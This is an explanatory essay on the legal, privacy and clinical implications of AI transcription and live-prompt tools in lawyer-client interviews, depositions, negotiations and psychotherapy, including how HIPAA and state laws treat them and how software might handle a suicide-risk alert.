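Suppose a warehouse worker tells her lawyer that her employer fired her for reporting a faulty forklift. The company decided on May 12 to fire her, so her claim fails if she reported the fault after that. The law firm's AI assistant is transcribing the interview.

The client first says she reported the forklift on May 14. The lawyer explains why that date would be a serious problem. She looks through her phone, finds the email she sent, and corrects the date to May 4. Her correction is honest, and the email proves the date. A lawyer taking notes by hand might have written only "Reported forklift May 4. Get email."

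A year later, the employer demands the transcript. The lawyer refuses, citing privilege. The employer replies that the firm gave up the privilege by sending the audio to a vendor with the right to train on it. If the judge agrees, the lawyer can still claim work-product protection, but Syracuse and colleagues warn that this usually won't protect a client's own words to her lawyer.

If the employer gets the transcript, its lawyer can ask the worker in front of a jury whether she first said May 14, and whether she changed her answer after her own lawyer told her that date would hurt her case. She has to answer yes to both, and it sounds as if her lawyer coached her. The email backs up her new date, but the jury may now doubt her on points where she has no email, such as what her manager told her privately.

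The handwritten note would give the employer much less to use and would have stronger legal protection. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to make a lawyer hand over material from witness interviews without a showing of need, and was especially protective of the lawyer's recollections of what witnesses had said. A verbatim transcript reveals less than selective notes about what the lawyer thought was important, so the lawyer has a weaker argument for withholding it as work product.

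The note does hide real evidence of a poor memory, as the employer could object, but the employer can still question the worker under oath about the date and demand the email. If clients expected their first attempts at remembering to reach the other side, they would tell their lawyers less, and the worker's lawyer might first hear about May 14 in court.

An AI summary could also keep the wrong date, just as a medical scribe kept the abandoned splint in the audit by Fox and colleagues. The firm might then put that date, May 14, in a court document. A quick check of the summary against the email would reveal the error.

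The full recording could also help the worker by showing that she found the right date herself and that her lawyer never suggested one. Before the interview, the firm should therefore weigh how useful a recording would be against the risk of an opponent getting it. Deleting the file after the employer has demanded it could lead to court penalties.

A fuller record of a meeting can conflict with the official minutes. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) describes a Delaware case from August 2026 in which an investor sued a company for rejecting its board candidates. According to the official minutes, the board had adopted a defensive measure to protect stockholders, but in the AI transcript, the chairman called it "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position". The case concerned board meetings, though, and the article doesn't describe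 a ruling on privilege.

The investor won its claim over the rejection of its candidates. The judge cited the transcripts when assessing the board's motives, though they didn't decide the case, and nothing in the opinion suggests that either side questioned their accuracy. Some corporate lawyers had already begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026).

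### Live suggestions in interviews, depositions and negotiations

Software can also advise the lawyer during the conversation. *NYSBA To Host Seminar on Using AI for Attorney-Client Conversations* (Melnitsky, 2025) describes AI that flags possible legal issues and lists questions in real time. In the forklift interview, if the software had prompted the lawyer to ask for written proof, the email might have come up before the worker guessed at the date. A prompt that the report "must be before May 12" would be useful to the lawyer but dangerous on a screen the client could see, because she would learn which answer wins.

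Filevine, an American legal software company, sells Depo CoPilot for depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. The company advertises that the product follows the testimony live and points out contradictions. A court reporter normally makes an official transcript anyway, so a second transcript adds less risk than it would in a client interview. The assistant's suggestions are more sensitive because they could reveal the lawyer's strategy, though under the reasoning in *Tremblay* the lawyer would have a good argument that they are work product.

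A live suggestion to the lawyer asking the questions is much like a note from a colleague, but showing one to the witness would be very different. Federal rules forbid objections that hint at an answer, and the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 508 (2023) condemns secretly coaching a witness during testimony. Lawyers can't text answers to a witness during a video deposition, so they shouldn't be able to have software display them.

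Under a proposed Florida Bar advisory opinion, AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). The proposal wouldn't obviously forbid an assistant that suggests questions, because the lawyer still decides whether to ask them, though this difference would shrink if the lawyer simply read out every suggestion.

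Negotiations raise a further problem, because the assistant may know the lowest offer the client would accept. If that figure appears on a shared screen, the client could lose money within minutes, and a later ruling on privilege would not get it back. The other side's lawyer might use the same vendor. The vendor would then need to keep the two firms' data separate, and neither client could easily check that it did.

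There is little evidence on whether any of this helps clients. Melnitsky's article announces a seminar and Filevine's description is advertising, so neither is evidence that lawyers who get live suggestions ask better questions or reach better settlements. The medical simulations are a poor substitute because they score answers against a known diagnosis, and a negotiation has no single right answer.

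Client interviews would be easier to test. Researchers could have lawyers interview actors who each know ten important facts and reveal them only when asked, then compare how many facts the lawyers uncover with and without the assistant. Some of the assistant's suggestions should be wrong, since lawyers may follow bad advice as physicians sometimes do. Researchers should also check whether the suggestions lead clients to change true answers into more convenient ones.

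## What changes in counselling and psychotherapy?

Therapy depends on clients saying things they would tell almost nobody else, so a recording that makes them hold back harms the treatment as well as their privacy. Many therapists believe AI scribes have this effect, but nobody appears to have measured it. AI suggestions can make helpers' messages more empathetic, but the evidence that AI support helps clients recover comes mainly from one small trial in which the vendor took part.

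### Why a recording matters more in therapy

Therapists rely almost entirely on what clients tell them, whereas doctors can treat many physical problems without knowing about a patient's private life. The US Supreme Court relied on this point in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which lets clients keep confidential therapy sessions out of federal court cases. The court reasoned that the mere possibility of disclosure could stop people from speaking frankly.

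Suppose a man sees a therapist after his marriage breaks down. In fifty minutes, he describes his wife's affair, his brother's drinking and the evening he frightened his daughter by shouting. The therapist might write, "Separation, poor sleep, worried about his temper. Continue weekly." A transcript would run to perhaps 7,000 words and include his relatives' secrets as well as his own. A year of weekly sessions could produce more than 300,000 words, including private details about relatives who never agreed to the recording.

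Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* describes how an opponent can use such a record. Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner, lost her job when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She then typed messages to a therapist through Talkspace, an app her employer provided as a benefit. When she brought a pregnancy discrimination claim, her therapist agreed to testify for her. The employer's lawyers got a court order for her records, including the messages. She lost the case because the judge found too little support for her claim.

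The therapist's planned testimony probably made the records easier to demand, so the case doesn't mean that any employer can read any employee's therapy records. But Kamrass's lawyer pointed out that ordinary therapy wouldn't have left written evidence of everything she discussed. Ordinary therapy can leave such evidence if the therapist uses an AI scribe.

### Does a transcript count as a therapist's private notes?

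The US federal privacy law HIPAA mostly treats mental health records like any other health records. The exception is psychotherapy notes. The Department of Health and Human Services defines these as a mental health professional's notes about a counselling conversation, kept separate from the rest of the client's record. With few exceptions, a clinic needs the client's permission to disclose them, even to another doctor treating the client. According to the American Psychiatric Association, insurers can review the ordinary record but not these notes.

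An AI-drafted progress note almost certainly doesn't get the special protection that HIPAA gives psychotherapy notes. HIPAA's definition of psychotherapy notes excludes summaries of symptoms, diagnosis, treatment plan and progress, which make up most of a progress note.

It is less clear whether HIPAA's special protection for psychotherapy notes covers a session transcript. The regulation, quoted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, covers notes "in any medium" that document the contents of a session, which could include a transcript that the therapist keeps separately. But HHS justifies the protection partly on the grounds that these are the therapist's personal notes and typically of no use to anyone else. A transcript made by a vendor's software and used to write the official record doesn't fit that reasoning well. Therapists would be safer assuming that transcripts lack the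 protection.

If transcripts did qualify as psychotherapy notes, clients would lose their right under HIPAA to see them. The man in the example could stop an insurer from reading his transcript but couldn't insist on reading it himself.

### Notes, scores and live prompts

Most AI products sold to therapists draft notes. Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* (2026), an NPR report, names Berries, SimplePractice and Blueprint, and gives typical prices of $19 to $99 a month. Kym Tolson, a therapist who uses Berries, says that notes now take her about two minutes per client instead of 15 to 20. At 25 sessions a week, that would save her at least five hours, far more than the trials in medicine suggest. Tolson also consults for Berries, but she warns that the software sometimes invents things and that therapists have to "double- and triple-check".

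Fabrications can be especially damaging in a therapy record. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that AI notes offered by Alma, a practice management company, mentioned suicidal thoughts or sexual abuse that nobody had brought up in the session. The article gives no figures, so the errors could be rare. Alma said it was working on the problem.

According to the same article, therapists who turned on SimplePractice's Note Taker on or after June 16, 2026, share de-identified transcripts with the company unless they opt out, while earlier users share them only if they opt in. SimplePractice says it removes all 18 kinds of identifier on HIPAA's list, deletes the audio immediately and uses the transcripts only to improve the instructions behind its AI features. It also says no AI system learns directly from the sessions.

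Those limits matter, but people from the same town may still recognise a head teacher who describes an affair with a colleague. The therapist also controls the setting, so a client who objects has to know about it and ask the therapist to change it.

Other software scores the therapist's technique. The American company Lyssn, for example, sells software that rates recorded sessions on skills such as asking open questions and reflecting back what the client has said. Supervisors usually have time to listen to only a few sessions, so software could give therapists much more feedback.

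Some evidence links technique scores to recovery. In a 2020 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Michael Ewbank and colleagues used AI to label what therapists did in about 90,000 typed sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Clients were more likely to improve when therapists spent more time on the therapy's own techniques. However, therapists may have had more time for those techniques with clients who had fewer crises, so the study doesn't show that raising a therapist's score would help clients. Employers could also use the scores to rank staff, with the usual risks of workplace monitoring.

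Live prompts suit typed support best, because the helper can read a suggestion before replying. In a spoken session, the therapist has to look away from the client to read one. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) argues that dividing attention between client, screen and prompts could make therapists miss emotional signals. This is plausible, but the paper is a commentary that relies heavily on research outside therapy.

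### What Kaiser's therapists and patients report

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, lets its mental health clinicians use Abridge. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) presents accounts from clinicians and patients who distrust Abridge. Several clinicians said they must get consent but can't tell patients where the recordings go, who can hear them or how long Kaiser keeps them, because nobody has told the clinicians.

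One of them, Ligia Pacheco, described an appointment she had as a patient. Her doctor told her that the app would be used, rather than asking her. She refused and the doctor stopped the recording, but she sensed discomfort afterwards and later changed doctors. Kaiser told American Community Media, the news organisation that conducted the interviews, that nobody is recorded without their knowledge and consent.

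Kaiser's original announcement supports one of The Markup's criticisms. Kaiser Permanente (2024) described "ambient listening technology" that summarises conversations and requires patient consent, but it did not say that the tool records visits, and it did not mention mental health.

Other claims are harder to check. Kaiser told American Community Media that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days, but didn't give Proof News a figure for *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*. UC Davis Health tells patients in *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* that it deletes Abridge recordings after 30 days. Proof News also found that Abridge's privacy policy lets it use de-identified conversations to develop products, while Kaiser says Abridge doesn't train AI on Kaiser patients' data. Both can be true if Kaiser negotiated stricter terms. But Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser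 social worker, says managers refused to show her union any proof of their privacy claims.

Marcucci-Morris also says that managers recommend Abridge to clinicians who face discipline over late notes. She considers this coercive, while Kaiser says that using Abridge is optional. She knows about such cases directly because she represents colleagues in them, but she also sits on the union's bargaining team. Kaiser's mental health workers in Northern California held a one-day strike in March 2026, partly over AI.

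Not every therapist at Kaiser dislikes the software. Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a pain clinic, told Proof News that the software's draft notes are "pretty darn good". She would still like Kaiser to destroy each recording once she has finished the note.

### Does being recorded change what clients say?

Marcucci-Morris believes that recording changes how patients behave in therapy, but she has chosen not to use Abridge, so she hasn't compared her own sessions with and without it. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist, told NPR that clients can subtly change what they disclose when they know something else is listening. Both views are informed opinions rather than measurements.

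The clearest account from a client concerns a recording she hadn't agreed to. Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, told her therapist that she wanted to research an AI notetaker before deciding. Halfway through the session, she realised the therapist's iPad was already recording. She froze briefly, then kept talking. She later cancelled her next appointment and found another therapist. Her experience shows how a secret recording can end a therapeutic relationship, but we can't infer from it how clients behave when they have agreed to be recorded.

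Older research did measure disclosure, using tape recorders. In a small experiment published in 1965, Roberts and Renzaglia compared counselling sessions in which clients knew about the recorder with sessions recorded secretly. Clients talked roughly the same amount in both, but they said more favourable things about themselves when they knew about the recorder and more unfavourable things when they didn't. Clients who want to look good on tape may avoid talking about the problems that therapy is meant to address.

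Those clients could expect a person to hear the tape, and people may react differently to software. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had an animated interviewer ask 239 people personal questions. Participants who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid to disclose personal information and showed more sadness than those who believed a person controlled it. This suggests people mainly fear human judgement. But an AI scribe doesn't replace the human listener, and it creates a transcript that other people might read later.

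Clients also hide a lot when sessions aren't recorded. In a survey of 547 therapy clients by Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber, 93% said they had lied to their therapist, and about three in ten said they had lied about suicidal thoughts. An AI scribe might therefore change what clients hide without visibly changing how much they talk.

### Do AI suggestions help the people being counselled?

The best-known trial of AI suggestions involved peer supporters, who have no clinical training. In 2023, Ashish Sharma and colleagues asked 300 users of TalkLife, an online support community, to reply to posts from people in distress. Half could use HAILEY, software that suggested phrases to add or replace.

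An automated measure rated the replies written with HAILEY as 19.6% more empathetic. The gain was 38.9% among supporters who said they found it hard to help others. But the developers had trained HAILEY to do well on a closely related measure, so human ratings are a fairer test. TalkLife users who compared replies found those written with HAILEY more empathetic about 47% of the time and those written without it about 37% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

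The trial measured how empathetic raters found the replies. It ran outside the live platform, so the people who wrote the posts didn't receive the replies, and nobody measured whether they felt better.

A later study came closer to professional counselling. In 2025, Ryan Louie and colleagues had 94 novice counsellors practise with clients simulated by AI. Those who also received AI feedback got better at asking questions and reflecting back what the client said. The others didn't improve at these skills, and their empathy declined. Like the earlier work, this study measured the helper's skill. The feedback was given in training rather than during a live session.

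The crisis counselling study *Are you an AI?* involved real clients. Reviewers rated AI-assisted messages as more empathetic, but those ratings don't show that the clients were safer or recovered sooner.

One trial did measure clients' symptoms. In 2023, Shiri Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues randomly assigned 47 adults at a community clinic to usual therapy or to therapy supported by Eleos, software that analyses sessions, drafts notes and gives the therapist feedback. After two months, depression scores had fallen by 34% with Eleos and 20% without it, and anxiety scores had fallen by 29% and 8% respectively.

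Those are large differences, but clients in the Eleos group also attended 67% more sessions, which could explain much of their improvement. The software may have helped to keep them coming, or, since the trial was so small, they may have been more committed from the start. The trial also can't separate the effect of feedback from that of faster notes, and several of the researchers worked for Eleos.

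### What therapy laws and professional guidance allow

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has been in force since August 1, 2025. The state's regulator, IDFPR (2025), presented it mainly as a way to stop computer programs from replacing qualified professionals, but it also covers therapists who use AI.

An Illinois Act allows therapists to use AI to prepare and maintain records, including therapy notes. If the software records or transcribes a session, they must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what purpose, and get written consent. The client can withdraw that consent, and agreeing to general terms that mention AI among other things doesn't count as consent. A violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act doesn't count physicians as licensed professionals, so its consent rule doesn't appear to cover psychiatrists.

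Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, produce treatment plans without their review, or "detect emotions or mental states". The last ban could affect even an AI scribe, which has arguably detected an emotion if it writes "client appeared anxious" in a draft when neither person mentioned anxiety.

It is less clear whether the Act allows live prompts. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) interprets the Act as letting professionals pass on AI-generated wording they judge appropriate. But the Act permits AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and its definitions of both exclude therapeutic communication. A regulator could therefore argue that the Act prohibits AI from supplying a therapist's next question.

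Five more states passed laws on AI therapy in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Maine's law, in effect since July, requires therapists to explain how the AI software collects and processes data from recorded sessions, according to Orrick's summary.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195*, which took effect in August, also requires written consent for AI recording and forbids therapists from turning away clients who refuse. Consent covers later sessions unless the purpose or manner of use materially changes. A clinic that added live prompts to its AI scribe would probably have to ask again, which a general notice alone doesn't ensure. According to Denver7's *Colorado lawmakers look to limit artificial intelligence use in licensed therapy*, the bill originally banned AI from detecting a client's emotions or mental state. The final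 law does not include that ban.

Professional rules apply in every state. The American Psychological Association's ethics code already required psychologists to get permission before recording a client's voice. In its 2025 guidance on AI, the association also tells them to be open with clients about the tools they use and to keep responsibility for clinical decisions. Proof News reports that the association advises providers who use AI scribes to store data for the minimum time necessary. A therapist following that advice has good reason to opt out of SimplePractice's transcript retention.

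### When the assistant detects a possible suicide risk

Suppose the man whose marriage broke down is talking about money and says his family "would manage better without me". The therapist asks about the money, but the assistant classifies the remark as a possible suicide risk, with fifteen minutes of the session left. The assistant could stay silent, show the therapist a private prompt, or automatically report the risk to the clinic's crisis team.

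| | Safety | Trust | Therapist's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | He may leave without anyone asking | No intrusion now, but serious damage if he later learns that the software noticed | The therapist must still spot the risk alone |
| Private prompt | The therapist can ask him before he leaves | Little harm if he knows that the software can do this | The therapist has a warning to assess and may have to explain ignoring it |
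| Automatic report | Others can act if the therapist doesn't | He may feel betrayed and stop talking about suicide | Others may act before the therapist has judged the risk |

False alarms matter much more when the software makes a report than when it prompts the therapist. Suppose that in 20 of every 1,000 sessions, the client is at risk and the therapist hasn't raised it, and that the software catches 80% of these sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would produce 16 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

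If only the therapist saw the prompts, those 49 false alarms would mostly lead to an unnecessary question. In 2014, Dazzi and colleagues reviewed research on asking people about suicide and found no study in which it significantly increased suicidal thoughts. If therapists followed up 14 of the 16 correct prompts, automatic reports could help at most the other two clients, and would include 49 reports about people who weren't at risk. Saving a life could justify many false reports, but this calculation holds only if clients keep speaking freely.

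Blanchard and Farber studied 66 clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. These are the clients' own explanations rather than a measured effect of reporting, but they suggest that automatic reports could discourage some of the clients most in need of help from disclosing suicidal thoughts.

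A prompt that only the therapist can see is therefore the best default in an ordinary session, where the therapist can ask what the client meant. It should quote the client's words, since "would manage better without me" is easier to judge than a risk score. Therapists also need to know that the software misses some cases, or automation bias could lead them to treat the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

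Automatic alerts make more sense when no therapist is present, such as when a client types a message at three in the morning. An on-call clinician could read the message and decide whether to phone the client. Even with a therapist in the room, the law may require a report once the therapist has assessed a serious threat. HIPAA's protection for psychotherapy notes has an exception for these mandatory warnings.

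In Illinois, even the private prompt may be illegal, because a suicide-risk alert seems to involve detecting a mental state. A vendor could argue that software that only highlights certain phrases detects words rather than mental states, but that argument gets weaker as the software gets better at interpreting the words. The ban protects clients from unreliable emotion scores, but it may also block a warning that many of them would want their therapist to see. Colorado's law appears to allow the prompt if the therapist reviews it and decides what to do.

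The therapist should explain the arrangement to the client before the first recording. They could say, "If the software picks up signs that you might be in danger, it will alert me and nobody else. I may have to get help if I think your life is at risk, but I'd talk to you about it first if I could."
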